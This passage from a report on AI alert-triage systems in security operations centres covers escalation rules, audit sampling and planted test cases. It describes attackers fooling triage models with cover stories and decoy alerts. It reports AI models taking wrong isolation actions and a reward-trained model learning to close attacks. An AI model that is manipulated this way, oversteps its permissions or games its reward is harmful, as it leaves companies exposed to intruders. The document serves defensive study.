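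**Verified claims.** Fan and colleagues propose that software should check every number and citation in an explanation and mark the ones it can't confirm. This would work well against cover stories, because some of the successful ones in Canale's simulation cited a ticket number as justification, which is easy to look up. The software would also have to confirm that the ticket covers the machine and time in question, because an attacker may have seen a real ticket number.

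Rajhans suggests that the screen should show when the AI has too little data or has never encountered a type of device. Missing records should be at least as prominent. The triage AI AIDA dismissed four of ten attacks when one of its searches returned no results. The screen should show whether a search found nothing, failed or was never run, since only the first is any evidence that nothing happened.

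**Original records.** Banstola and colleagues have the best field evidence on showing analysts the original records. Their assistant first reported its search results as text. The text was correct, but analysts would not accept it, and one insisted on repeating every search by hand. The researchers then made the software take a screenshot of each page it consulted. The language model could write only text, so it could not invent an image. In 95 of the next 105 tickets, analysts kept at least some of the screenshots in their final report. Only three tickets date from before the change, so a before-and-after comparison means little.

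In line with this experience, *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone.

A genuine record can mislead if it is unrelated to the case. In one ticket, a detection rule's documentation linked to a known piece of malware as an example. The assistant looked up that malware and reported it as though it were on the computer. A screenshot of the malware's page would be authentic, but nothing connected the malware to the computer.

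In the same study, analysts disagreed with the AI's verdict in a third of tickets, so they were thinking for themselves. But they changed its verdict to a more serious one in only two tickets, both of which the AI had called uncertain. They changed none of its 38 "harmless" verdicts. All 38 may have been right, but the study had no independent way to check.

**Reasons against the verdict.** Rajhans recommends also showing analysts why a verdict might be wrong, for example that an alert is 80% likely to be a threat but the intruder has not moved to other machines. The experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues suggests a risk in relying on the AI to supply these reasons. People who saw the diagram of reasons for and against opened links on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for people who saw no confidence information. Those who saw the diagram also became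 less sure of their own answers. Many seem to have treated the AI's account of both sides as a substitute for checking.

Their remaining searches were better aimed, since they searched about twice as often when the AI was wrong. That is encouraging for ordinary mistakes, but an attacker who has shaped the evidence may have shaped both sides of the argument. Counter-evidence is safer when it comes from fixed checks that run on every alert, such as whether any other machine has contacted the address.

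**Manipulation warnings.** A permanent notice that the evidence may be manipulated is easy to add, but analysts will soon stop noticing it. They would keep noticing a warning that appeared only on particular cases, but software that looks for suspicious instructions will not detect a cover story that explains an attack as maintenance.

The software could instead test how much the verdict depends on text that an outsider could have written. It would remove that text, run the AI again and warn the analyst if the verdict changed from "harmless" to "malicious". Each call to the more capable model in Canale's tests cost less than a cent and took about six seconds, so cost is not an obstacle. Random variation is more of a problem, because that model can give different answers to the same input even with its randomness set to zero. The software might therefore need to repeat each test several times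 before warning the analyst.

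## Escalation rules: what the AI may decide alone

A better screen helps only with the cases that reach an analyst. An escalation rule determines which cases do, and which the triage AI may close or act on alone. The rule needs inputs, such as the AI's confidence or the value of the machine involved. It also needs a threshold for sending a case to a person, and a default for when an input is missing or nobody responds.

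The default for alerts with insufficient evidence is easy to overlook. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay et al., 2025) describes a triage AI that splits each investigation between specialised agents. Its threshold for escalation is cautious, since an alert goes to a person if any agent finds grounds to escalate. But when the evidence is insufficient, the system labels the alert "undetermined" and groups it with those that need no action. An attacker who could keep the relevant records out of the logs would benefit from that default.

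Missing records have a large effect on AI verdicts. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* introduces ALERT-BENCH, a test in which an AI starts from a single alert and searches recorded company logs for evidence. It compares five common ways of organising a language model's reasoning. When none of their searches returned a record, four of the five dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. One of them dismissed 98.6% of attacks when it found no records and 30.3% when at least one search found something. It is safer for the AI to treat an empty search as inconclusive and leave the case open for a person.

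### How unlikely an attack has to be

Suppose the AI has judged an alert harmless, and the SOC must decide whether a person should check it. Let *p* be the chance that the alert is an attack after all, *d* the chance that a reviewer would catch it, *L* the loss this would prevent, and *c* the cost of the review. The review always costs *c* and saves *p* × *d* × *L* on average. Closing the alert unseen is therefore worthwhile only when:

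*p* × *d* × *L* < *c*, or equivalently *p* < *c* ÷ (*d* × *L*)

Twelve minutes of an analyst's time at $100 an hour costs $20. If *d* is 0.5, close to the 54% of wrongly cleared attacks that analysts caught in Microsoft's trial, and *L* is $100,000, then *p* must be below 0.04%, or one in 2,500.

Many rules let an AI close an alert when it is 90% confident that the alert is harmless. Even if that confidence is perfectly calibrated, the chance of an attack is 10%, which is 250 times the 0.04% limit. Closing such an alert without review saves the SOC $20 but adds an average of $5,000 in losses that review would have prevented. To meet the limit, the AI's confidence would have to be well calibrated and at least 99.96%.

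The limit depends on how much an intrusion into the machine would cost. For a test computer where an intrusion would cost $2,000, the limit is 2%. For a server that controls everyone's passwords, where an intrusion might cost $5 million, it is one in 125,000, so in practice the AI should never close that server's alerts alone.

A low *d* raises the limit, which can mislead a SOC. If analysts approve every "harmless" verdict without looking, *d* is zero and the formula allows the AI to close every alert without review. That is correct given the current quality of review, but the SOC could also improve the review. *SIR-Bench* cites operational data in which Tier 2 analysts detect 85–90% of real attacks. With *d* in that range, the limit falls to about 0.02%.

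Some triage AIs come close to the limit even when nobody is trying to fool them. In the first worked example, 10 of 1,010 daily alerts were real. At the error rates in its published test, AIDA would close about 988 harmless alerts and 0.31 attacks a day, so *p* would be about 0.03%. The agent in *SIR-Bench* would be almost exactly at the 0.04% limit. AIDA would exceed the limit if attackers raised its miss rate from 3% to just over 4%. The *SIR-Bench* agent missed 0.7% of password-guessing attacks and 6% of attacks that exploited misconfigured systems. For the misconfiguration alerts, *p* would be about 0.07%, so a single threshold for every type of alert would be too lax for some.

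The formula assumes that the SOC can always get another review for $20. When four analysts can open only 160 of 400 alerts, reviewing one alert also means skipping another and missing whatever they would have found in it. They may then leave alerts above the limit unopened and label them "not reviewed", as in a flood.

Training can give a model a much laxer threshold for closing alerts without anyone choosing it. Canale trained a small triage model by reinforcement learning. For a false alarm, the model received a reward of 1 for closing it and 0 for sending it to a person. For an attack, it received −1 for closing it and 0.5 for sending it to a person. If an alert has probability *p* of being an attack, closing it earns 1 − 2*p* on average and sending it to a person earns 0.5*p*. Closing therefore earns more whenever *p* is below 40%, which is 1,000 times the limit in the example.

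After this training, the model closed between 43% and 86% of attacks of unfamiliar types across the six runs, up from 36%. The reward may explain this, but Canale could not confirm it. Making the penalty for closing an attack five times larger lowered the threshold to about 15%, with mixed results.

### Which inputs an attacker can change

A threshold is only as reliable as its inputs. The table lists six possible inputs and how an attacker might influence each.

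| Input | Example of a rule | How an attacker could influence it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence | Close only at 90% or above | Write a convincing cover story |
| Risk computed outside the model | Escalate when detection rules add up to a high score | Act slowly or set off fewer rules |
| Value of the system | Never close alerts on the password server | Start on an ordinary machine |
| Novelty | Escalate any program the company has never run | Use familiar tools |
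| Disagreement between models | Escalate if any model objects | Find a story that convinces them all |
| Signs of manipulation | Escalate any text addressed to an AI | Avoid instructions, or plant them in harmless traffic to waste time |

**Confidence** is the easiest input to obtain and among the easiest to manipulate. In *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use one model to sort alerts into categories such as malware or reconnaissance. If its confidence is below about 60%, the alert goes to a general model or to a person. This catches alerts that are hard to categorise, but an attacker may prefer to trigger an alert that is easy to categorise and looks unimportant. Zhao and colleagues called evasion through artificial logs "theoretically possible but undemonstrated in practice". Canale has since demonstrated it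 in simulation, using cover stories.

Combining the AI's confidence with another input helps block attacks. Canale repeated the cover-story attacks on two Gemini models with a rule that allowed closure only at 90% confidence and with a separate risk score below 0.9. The attacker's success rate fell from 56% to 30% within eight tries against the smaller model, and from 17% to 8% within four tries against Gemini 4.

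**Risk computed outside the model** is harder to influence with words. In Canale's system, each warning sign raises the risk score of the person or machine involved:

new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − *w*), where *w* = *s* ÷ (1 + *f* ÷ 10)

Here *s* is the detection rule's score and *f* is how many times a day the rule fires. A rule that scores 0.9 and fires once a day has a weight of 0.82, and two signs with that weight bring the risk to 0.97. If the same rule fires 90 times a day, its weight is 0.09. A claim that the activity is routine maintenance does not change any of these numbers.

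An attacker can still influence the score through their actions. The risk halves every six hours, so an intruder who waits a day between steps starts each one with a nearly clean record. An attacker could also reduce a rule's weight by making it fire often.

Escalating alerts by a machine's value protects specific machines well, because an attacker can't make the password server less important. But it depends on accurate records. When Canale removed the list of who owned which device, the system raised 64% more false positives.

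Novelty becomes much less useful as a sign of an attack when a company constantly installs new software. In Canale's simulation, 300 new harmless programs a day, installed in the ordinary course of business, cut detection of attacks that used new malicious programs from 70% to 5%, because the system had learned to discount new programs.

Disagreement between triage approaches can reveal many errors. The best of the five approaches in ALERT-BENCH flagged only 60% of the 225 attack alerts, but 88% were flagged by at least one of the five. Escalating every alert that any of them flagged would send analysts 342 of the 1,247 alerts, including 143 harmless ones. AIDA, which the ALERT-BENCH researchers designed, caught 97% of the attacks and sent analysts only about 230 alerts. All five approaches ran on the same model, GPT-4.1, so a cover story that got past one might well get past the others.

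Asking a model to check its own work is a poor substitute for disagreement. One approach that reviewed its own decisions corrected 16 errors but introduced 79, and another corrected 25 but introduced 132.

Escalation rules should use **signs of manipulation** only to raise an alert's priority. The absence of such signs is weak evidence that no one is manipulating the AI, because successful cover stories contain no instructions to it.

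### The one-way rule

Under a one-way rule, the AI may raise a case's priority freely but may lower it only within fixed limits. Attackers who manipulate the AI can then create extra work for analysts, but they can't remove a case from the queue unless it falls within those limits.

The limits on what the AI may decide alone determine how much work the rule saves. If the AI could never downgrade an alert, analysts would still have to review all of them. If it could close any alert except those on the most valuable systems, it would save much more time, but an intruder who started on an ordinary laptop could still manipulate its decisions.

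Raising an alert's priority can also do harm, because an attacker who gets the AI to raise decoys can keep analysts from reaching the real attack, as a flood of alerts would. Analysts who can review 160 alerts a day might therefore take 120 from the top of the AI's ranking and 40 from the top of a ranking by a fixed risk score that the AI can't change.

The rule also has to cover what the system learns from closures. Many SOCs use past decisions to stop detectors from repeating false alarms. Ndichu and colleagues found no formal, auditable way to do this without risking "attacker-controlled blind spots". If the AI wrongly closes 50 alerts about one machine and the detector then stops raising them, neither the AI nor a person will see future alerts of that kind. Only closures that a person has confirmed should change a detection rule, and each change needs an expiry date.

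### Canale's pipeline: setting limits before the model decides

Canale tested a limited form of the one-way rule in November 2026 on a simulated company with 343 laptops and other devices and 23 internal services. The company's 35 kinds of log recorded about 415,000 events a day. Canale added 26 types of attack and many harmless activities that resembled them, such as engineers using emergency access during a real outage. The main measure was how many attacks a system found with no more than ten false positives a day.

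Canale also introduced a useful measure of the harm an AI does, the number of detected attacks it erases. An attack often raises several alerts, and it counts as erased only if the AI closes all of them, because a single remaining alert still gives an analyst a chance to find the attack. In terms of the catch rate, this measures whether an attack can still reach a reviewer after a wrong verdict, but not whether the reviewer would recognise it.

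In the first experiment, the language model could close any alert it judged harmless with at least 70% confidence. The simulation contained 73 attacks, and the detectors had found 39 of them.

| Arrangement | False positives a day | Detected attacks erased, of 39 | Attacks still visible, of 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors alone | 32.7 | – | 39 |
| With Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 17 (44%) | 22 |
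| With Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 (31%) | 27 |
| With flash-lite, limited by confidence and risk | 7.3 | 11 (28%) | 28 |

Both models removed about 90% of the false positives, which would look excellent if only workload were measured. But they also removed between 31% and 44% of the attacks that the detectors had found.

The complete pipeline added better detection and a fixed policy that decided in advance what the model could close:

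1. Rare, severe warning signs go straight to analysts.
2. Any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more goes to analysts without the model seeing it.
3. The model judges the remaining alerts and may close one only if it is at least 90% confident that it is harmless.
4. Everything else goes to analysts.

Canale ran this pipeline with Gemini 4 in three two-day simulations ("worlds"). The detectors found 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 (80%) would reach analysts regardless of the model's verdict, and only the other 25 depended on it. All 25 still reached analysts, and Gemini 4 cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. It closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open.

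The policy accounts for only part of this result. Canale also ran the improved detectors without limiting what Gemini 4 could close, and Gemini 4 erased only four of the 127 attacks. The improved detectors linked events from different systems, so each attack raised more alerts and was harder to erase. In one world, Gemini 4 left 37% of attacks visible with the simpler detectors and 67% with the improved ones, with the same number of false positives.

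The limits were still cheap. They overrode 72 of Gemini 4's closures and caught four attacks, so analysts had to review 18 extra alerts for each attack caught. At $20 a review, that is $360 per attack.

Canale then tested the pipeline in harder conditions.

| Test | Attacks | Found by the detectors | Then erased by Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original three worlds | 209 | 127 (61%) | 0 |
| Three fresh worlds | 216 | 128 (59%) | 4 |
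| Unfamiliar attack types in the original worlds | 81 | 14 (17%) | 0 |

The fresh worlds, which Canale generated after fixing the design, showed that the perfect score had been partly luck.

A larger weakness was that the pipeline missed most attacks of unfamiliar types. Canale had tuned the detection rules on 16 types of attack, and the pipeline found 88% of those attacks but only 17% of attacks of the other ten types. Most attacks of those ten types never raised an alert that reached Gemini 4, so the model was not responsible for missing them, and no escalation rule could have sent them to a person.

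The adaptive attacker from Canale's cover-story test also failed to hide any of seven attacks from the complete pipeline, with four tries at each. Twice it persuaded the model to close the targeted alert, but the attack had also raised another alert that contained no text the attacker could write. An eighth attack raised only one alert, which Gemini 4 first kept open but closed when Canale ran it again, without any manipulation.

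Seven attempts are too few to establish that the pipeline is safe. An attacker that succeeded on a third of its attempts would still fail seven times in a row in about 6% of such tests. The attacker was also a small model, flash-lite. The explanation for its failure is still plausible, and it suggests that a case should close only when every alert linked to it is eligible for closure, including alerts based on records that an outsider can't write.

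The study has one author, and its main results come from a simulation with ideal logs and complete records of who owns what. The simulated company's 200 employees face about 49 attacks a day. Real attacks are much rarer, so false alarms would make up far more of the analysts' work. When Canale tried the detectors on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the detectors found the activity of a team playing the attackers only once within a limit of 100 false positives a day. Those records came from a single source, which left little to link. The result suggests that the benefit of linking alerts depends on broader logging than many organisations have.

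### How other systems hand cases to people

Among the other systems from 2025 and 2026, *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) sets the strictest condition for letting an AI close alerts. For each type of alert, a language model writes a set of triage instructions and tests them on 100 past alerts from a real SOC. The system uses only instructions that missed none of the attacks among those alerts. If no version passes, every alert of that type goes to people.

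The instructions that passed were then tested on 150 later alerts of each type. In three of the four types, they missed no attacks and closed about a third of the harmless alerts in one type, nearly half in another and 98% in the third. In the fourth, they missed 19% of the attacks.

A perfect record on past alerts is weaker evidence than it sounds. Two of the four sets of past alerts contained only eight and nine attacks. Instructions that miss one attack in five would still pass a test with eight attacks about 17% of the time, and the system tries many versions, which makes it more likely that one passes by chance. The system also learns what counts as an attack from analysts' past decisions, so an attack they wrongly closed counts as harmless. Chen and colleagues assume that nobody has manipulated those records.

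AIDA decides whether to close an alert based on the quality of the evidence rather than a past record. One agent investigates and proposes a verdict, another challenges it, and a third decides. The third agent may close an alert only if there is positive evidence that it is harmless or if the investigation has been thorough enough. AIDA averaged 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one.

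The debate between the agents seems to have contributed little to finding attacks. In all 31 cases where the deciding agent overturned a proposal, it correctly closed a false alarm. In a smaller test, the investigating agent working alone caught the same share of attacks as the full system. AIDA's low miss rate more likely comes from its stricter demand for evidence. But a cover story also supplies "positive evidence that it is harmless", and the researchers did not test AIDA on planted evidence.

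| System | When a person sees the alert | Attacks missed in its own test |
|---|---|---|
| Canale's pipeline with Gemini 4 | High risk, or the model is less than 90% confident that it is harmless | None of the 127 detected, then 4 of 128 |
| AIDA | The evidence isn't good enough to close it | 3% |
| *SIR-Bench* agent | The agent judges it a real attack | 3% |
| REFINE | The instructions call for it, or no instructions passed the test | 0% in three alert types, 19% in the fourth |
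| Zhao and colleagues' system | Low confidence about the alert's category | 6.5% of high-risk and critical alerts |
| CORTEX | Any specialised agent finds grounds to escalate | No separate figure in its main results |

The systems faced different attacks, so the last column isn't a ranking. Canale's figures also leave out attacks that the detectors missed, and they count whole attacks instead of single alerts.

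CORTEX achieved an F1 score of 0.78 for alerts that needed action, compared with 0.66 for a single agent using the same tools. Its reported false-positive rate was also lower, at 14.2% instead of 24.9%, but it took 152 seconds per alert instead of 45. However, Wei and colleagues define the false-positive rate using alerts the system wrongly called "non-actionable", which, read literally, would make it a measure of missed attacks. They also acknowledge that CORTEX can be sensitive to prompt injection.

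Of the six, only Canale's pipeline faced an attacker who tried to change the AI's verdict. A buyer can learn how the other five handle ordinary mistakes, but has almost no evidence of how they handle mistakes caused by an attacker.

### Permission to act

An AI needs separate permissions for closing alerts and for taking actions such as isolating a machine or disabling an account, because a wrong closure leaves an intruder undisturbed, while a wrong action disrupts the company's own work. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) places AI systems on a single scale of five levels, from manual work to full autonomy. One level can't describe an AI that may isolate a laptop but not close an alert, which is sometimes the safest combination.

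The threshold for action needs its own calculation. Let *g* be the loss that acting now would prevent, compared with waiting for a person, and *w* the cost of acting on a harmless machine. Acting is worthwhile when *p* × *g* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *w*, which means:

*p* > *w* ÷ (*w* + *g*)

Isolating an accounts laptop overnight might cost $500 if the alert is false and prevent $50,000 of damage if it is real, so the AI should act when the chance of an attack is above 1%. Isolating the server that takes customers' payments might cost $200,000 if the alert is false. If that would also prevent $50,000 of damage, the AI should act only when the chance of an attack is above 80%.

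The AI may close alerts about the laptop that fall below the earlier limit of 0.04%, and it may isolate the laptop for alerts above 1%. Alerts between those two limits can wait for a person.

Language models have shown poor restraint when given the power to act. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models on simulated incidents in which they could isolate machines, block web domains and reset accounts. Some of the evidence contained text meant to mislead them. Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat. But they took at least one wrong action in 45% to 82.5% of incidents, and only 38% to 54% of their actions came after they had checked trusted evidence about the target.

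GPT-5.2 acted in every incident, usually about a quarter of the way through, and made the most mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically waited until two thirds of the way through and made the fewest.

Each model handled only 40 incidents, and newer models may be more careful. The instructions also listed every available action with examples, which may have encouraged the models to take those actions. Even so, the results show that a model can recognise the threat and also isolate the wrong machine. An attacker could exploit this to trick the AI into shutting down part of the business.

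Canale compared human review of every alert with automatic action by the AI, using the simulation with 73 attacks. When people reviewed every alert, they had 76 reviews a day and contained 32 attacks, after a median of 28.7 minutes. When the AI acted on its own verdicts, it contained only 17 attacks, but in a median of 8.9 minutes, and it left people six reviews a day. Two of its 16 daily actions hit harmless activity, such as an engineer working on a real outage.

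The AI probably contained fewer attacks because it could also close alerts. When it judged an attack harmless, it closed the alert before a person could contain the attack. An AI that could isolate machines but had to leave all other alerts to people might achieve most of the speed without losing attacks this way. Canale did not test that combination.

Other designers keep the AI from acting at all. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a prototype that can only recommend closing or escalating an alert. A separate layer of software restricts it to reading data and records every decision. The prototype got all six test alerts right, but six is too few to show how well it works. The restriction is still valuable because it holds even if an attacker has fooled the AI.

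### An urgent alert with no analyst free

The 02:40 download on the accounts laptop, with its cover story about overnight maintenance, is a good test of these rules. Suppose the download is an attack and the intruder will try the password server at 03:10, nearly four hours before the next analyst starts at 07:00.

| Rule | What happens overnight | When a person first looks |
|---|---|---|
| The AI closes the alert if it is 90% confident | The cover story works and the alert closes | Possibly never |
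| High-risk alerts go to an analyst | The alert waits at the top of an unread queue | 07:00 |
| If nobody responds within ten minutes, the system phones the person on call | The phone rings at 02:50 | Perhaps 03:10 |
| The system isolates the laptop for a limited time and phones the person on call | The laptop loses its connection at 02:41 | Perhaps 03:10 |

A rule that sends a case to a person is of little use if nobody is available for the next four hours. The fixed policy in Canale's pipeline would have the same problem, since it ends by passing the alert to analysts. An escalation rule therefore needs a time limit and a next step if nobody answers in time, and that step should never be to close the alert.

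Phoning someone may be too slow here, because the intruder reaches the password server just as that person opens the laptop's logs. Isolating the laptop is fast enough and, at the costs in the example, worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above 1%. It is also easy to reverse, since someone can reconnect the laptop and IT can repeat the update if the download turns out to be genuine maintenance.

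If the AI's verdict controlled isolation, the cover story could still prevent it. A fixed rule should therefore trigger isolation, for example when a scripting tool fetches a file from an address new to the company and the IT schedule shows no update. Under the same one-way rule that applies to priorities, the AI may request isolation in other cases, but its "harmless" verdict must not cancel an isolation that the fixed rule has triggered.

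Attackers can also abuse automatic isolation. They might trigger the rule on dozens of laptops to disrupt the company, or to annoy managers into switching it off. The SOC can limit the system to, say, five isolations an hour and exclude machines the business can't run without. When the system reaches that limit, it should phone the person on call at once, because an attacker may have used up the five isolations to keep a sixth machine from being isolated.

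The AI should not have permission to isolate the password server, because that could lock everyone out. The system could instead block the one laptop from reaching the server, which causes little disruption if the alert is false. If the intruder is already on the server, only a person can weigh the damage against a company-wide shutdown. For the few machines like this, the SOC has to pay someone to be awake at all hours.

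## Checking what the AI has closed

Even a careful escalation rule lets the AI close some real attacks, and nobody will notice them unless the SOC reviews closed alerts. A SOC can audit these alerts for three purposes, each of which needs a different method: to estimate how often the AI is wrong, to find the particular attacks it has closed, or to measure whether analysts still correct it.

| Question | Suitable method | What can still go unnoticed |
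|---|---|---|
| How often does the AI close an attack? | Random sample of closures | Attacks that reviewers also mistake for harmless activity |
| Which closed alerts were attacks? | Sample weighted by risk, searches using new threat information | Attacks with no known warning sign |
| Do analysts correct the AI? | Planted cases with wrong verdicts | Failures on attacks unlike the planted ones |

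### What a random sample can find

Suppose the AI closes 3,000 alerts in a day, five of them attacks, and reviewers open some of the closures at random. With *n* reviews, *N* closures and *k* attacks, the chance that the sample contains at least one attack is very nearly:

chance = 1 − (1 − *n* ÷ *N*)^*k*

| Closures reviewed, of 3,000 | Hours at 12 minutes each | Chance of including at least one of the five attacks |
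|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 | 5% |
| 300 | 60 | 41% |
| 600 | 120 | 67% |
| 1,350 | 270 | 95% |

Finding no attacks in 30 reviews provides little reassurance. When reviewers find none in a random sample of *n* closed alerts, the share of attacks among all closed alerts could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence. For 30 reviews, that is 10%, or 300 attacks a day if the AI closes 3,000 alerts a day.

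Random sampling is much better at estimating the error rate than at catching intruders, because results add up over time. After 100 days at 30 reviews a day, reviewers would have found only about five of the 500 attacks that the AI closed. But five attacks in 3,000 reviews is enough to estimate that 0.17% of closures are attacks, with a 95% range of roughly 0.05% to 0.4%.

Showing that an AI is good enough takes longer. In the earlier example of a $100,000 intrusion, the limit was one attack in 2,500 closures. To show with 95% confidence that the AI stays within that limit, reviewers would have to check about 7,500 randomly chosen closures and find no attacks, which would cost $150,000.

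The share of closures that are attacks is also different from the share of attacks that the AI closes, which earlier sections called *q*. If analysts confirm 45 other attacks a day among the alerts the AI passes on, *q* is 5 ÷ 50, or 10%, with a range of about 3.5% to 21% because of uncertainty in the sample. In the phishing trial, automatic closure became worse than having no AI when *q* reached about 7%, and advised review became worse at about 17%. Even 3,000 reviews weren't enough to tell whether this AI's *q* was above or below either threshold.

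### Weighting the sample by risk

Reviewers find more attacks if they focus on closures where the AI is most likely to be wrong. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 closures have a warning sign, those 300 include four of the five attacks, and reviewers can open 100 closures.

| Reviews with the sign / without it | Chance of finding an attack | Chance if the attacker avoids the sign in all five attacks |
|---|---|---|
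| 10 / 90 (the same rate for both) | 16% | 16% |
| 50 / 50 | 53% | 9% |
| 80 / 20 | 71% | 4% |

An empty search is a good warning sign that the AI may have closed a real attack. The AIs in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* dismissed far more attacks when their searches found no records. The type of alert is another sign, because the agent in *SIR-Bench* missed attacks on misconfigured systems far more often than it missed password guessing.

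Rare but serious types of attack need their own share of the reviews. Of the 225 attack alerts used to test AIDA, 220 came from scans of a website, and only two came from an intruder gaining administrator rights. An AI that dismissed both would lower its overall detection rate by less than one percentage point.

Reviewers can still estimate the error rate from a weighted sample if they count each attack they find in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. Under the 80/20 plan, an attack found among the 300 flagged closures counts as 300 ÷ 80, or about four attacks. One found among the other 2,700 counts as 2,700 ÷ 20, or 135 attacks, so a single discovery can change the estimate substantially. It is simpler to measure the error rate with a small, purely random sample and use the weighted one to find attacks.

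### Why the selection must be unpredictable

Inspection games, a branch of game theory, cover the last column of the table. In these games, an inspector can check only some cases and an opponent chooses where to offend. *Don’t Bury your Head in Warnings* gives an example that Schlenker, Xu and colleagues developed with US Air Force experts. If analysts inspect only alerts from high-value systems, an attacker who learns this can keep to lower-value systems and evade detection indefinitely.

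Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization*, set out a game with four steps:

1. The defender sorts alerts into types and decides how likely each possible order of inspection is to be used.
2. The attacker learns those probabilities and chooses the attack with the highest expected gain, which is the chance of escaping detection times the value of the attack, minus its cost.
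3. The defender draws an order at random and inspects alerts until time runs out.
4. The defender detects the attack if the inspected alerts include any that it raised.

The attacker is assumed to know the policy because they could obtain the same software. Only the result of the draw is secret. Laszka and colleagues also suggest inspecting the alerts within each type in random order, so that an attacker gains nothing by timing an attack carefully.

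Researchers proved that finding the best policy for choosing which alerts to check is computationally hard, but a shortcut produced policies that came close to it. With seven types of alert, the shortcut took under 17 seconds on average, compared with more than nine minutes for finding the best policy. The shortcut also came close on alerts about staff access to patient records at a US hospital. The researchers did not compare either method with the way the hospital chose alerts, so the study doesn't show how much a real organisation would gain.

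*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) compares its policy with an ordinary one, using alerts from Suricata, a widely used intrusion detector that ranks alerts by fixed priorities. In the simulation, about 92,000 false alerts arrived every half hour, and in the main comparison the defender could inspect around 1,000.

One of their attacks shows the problem with fixed priorities. It targets a website and raises six alerts, all in a medium-priority category. About 48,000 false alerts have high priority, so a defender who follows the ranking never reaches the six. If the defender instead splits 1,000 inspections evenly among the seven categories, about 143 go to the category that holds the six alerts and some 1,600 false ones, which gives about a 43% chance of inspecting at least one of the six.

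Across all the attacks, the even split led to significantly lower losses than Suricata's priorities. A policy trained by machine learning against a simulated attacker did 50% better than the even split. Both results assume that analysts recognise every attack they inspect, but real analysts miss some.

Unpredictability can be a disadvantage against unsophisticated attackers. In a second test, on credit card fraud, an older policy beat the trained one by 8% to 13% when the attacker simply chose the most damaging attacks, but did worse than the trained one when the attacker adapted.

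A SOC can apply the main lesson without solving a game. It should give every closure some chance of review and draw a new random sample each day, after the AI has closed the day's alerts. Neither the AI nor anyone who can influence it should be able to see the sample in advance. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) also models how an audit can deter some people from attacking at all. Deterrence seems much more likely to work on an employee who could lose their job than on a criminal in another country.

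### Planted test cases

A random sample of real closures contains too few attacks to measure how well analysts correct the AI. A SOC can plant known attacks wrongly marked "harmless", as Bono did in Microsoft's trial, and count how many the analysts correct.

The catch rate depends on how many wrong verdicts reach a reviewer and how often reviewers correct the ones they see. Suppose reviewers see 1% of closures and correct 60% of the planted attacks the SOC shows them. They would then catch 0.6% of the attacks the AI missed. A SOC that reported 60% as its catch rate would be ignoring the 99% of closures its reviewers never open.

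Small numbers of planted cases give very rough results. If analysts correct 12 of 20, the true rate could be from 36% to 81%. If they correct 60 of 100, the range narrows to 50% to 70%. Measuring the team over several months makes more sense than ranking individuals on five cases each, which would mostly reward luck.

Planted cases can also correct the estimate from the random sample. If reviewers recognise 80% of planted attacks, the sample of 3,000 closures in which they found five attacks probably contained about six.

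Planted cases have to look real when an analyst investigates them. If the analyst looks up the laptop named in an alert and finds no matching logs, they will know it is a test. One solution is to run a harmless imitation of an attack on a real machine, so that the company's systems record it. The software should reveal the test as soon as an analyst escalates it, before anyone disconnects the machine. It must also keep planted cases out of the data that the AI and the detectors learn from.

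### What airports have learned from planted threats

Airports have used planted tests for many years. In a method called threat image projection, their X-ray machines add pre-recorded images of guns, knives and bombs to pictures of passengers' bags. Screeners find out after each planted image whether they caught it. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

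Riz à Porta and colleagues studied a European airport where screeners caught 88% of the planted threats. They had 51 professional screeners rate how realistic 600 of the threat images were. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, because the threat was badly placed or because no terrorist would hide it there. This was true of 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat inside a bag.

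Unrealistic threats should be easier to spot, so the 88% probably overstates how many real ones screeners would catch. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, since those who do well on planted images also tend to do well in certification tests.

Planted threats may also improve detection by making targets less rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search screens of letters for a target that appeared in 10% of the real trials. The researchers added 50 trials with feedback to 250 real ones. Some students got the extra trials scattered among the real ones, all with a target, and others got them in a single block, half with a target. Both versions raised detection in the real trials without increasing false alarms, which is encouraging given the earlier warning from Sawyer and colleagues that artificial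 signals cause more of them.

But the benefit was limited to targets like the planted ones. In another experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. A later eye-tracking experiment found that planted targets drew people's eyes to similar shapes but did not make them examine more of the screen, which may explain the result. If the same happens in triage, a SOC that plants only phishing emails will make its analysts better at finding phishing emails but not other attacks.

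Some of this applies to SOCs. Like screeners, analysts look for rare threats, seldom learn whether they were right, and can learn to recognise artificial cases. However, a screener judges a single picture, while an analyst may compare records from several systems, so a convincing planted alert takes more work to make. Attacks on computers also change far faster than guns, so a SOC has to keep renewing its collection of planted alerts. Most importantly, the airport method tests whether people notice a threat, but a SOC needs to know whether they notice one after an AI has told them it is harmless.

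### Review without the AI's verdict

When the aim is to find attacks, reviewers should not see the AI's verdict or explanation. In Microsoft's trial, analysts who saw neither caught far more of the attacks the AI had labelled harmless. Planted cases that test whether analysts correct the AI in normal work should instead display the wrong verdict.

If the audit queue contains only cases that the AI has closed, reviewers will know the verdict even when it is hidden. The SOC can avoid this by mixing the sampled closures with alerts that the AI has escalated. Mixing also makes attacks more common in the queue, which should help reviewers stay attentive.

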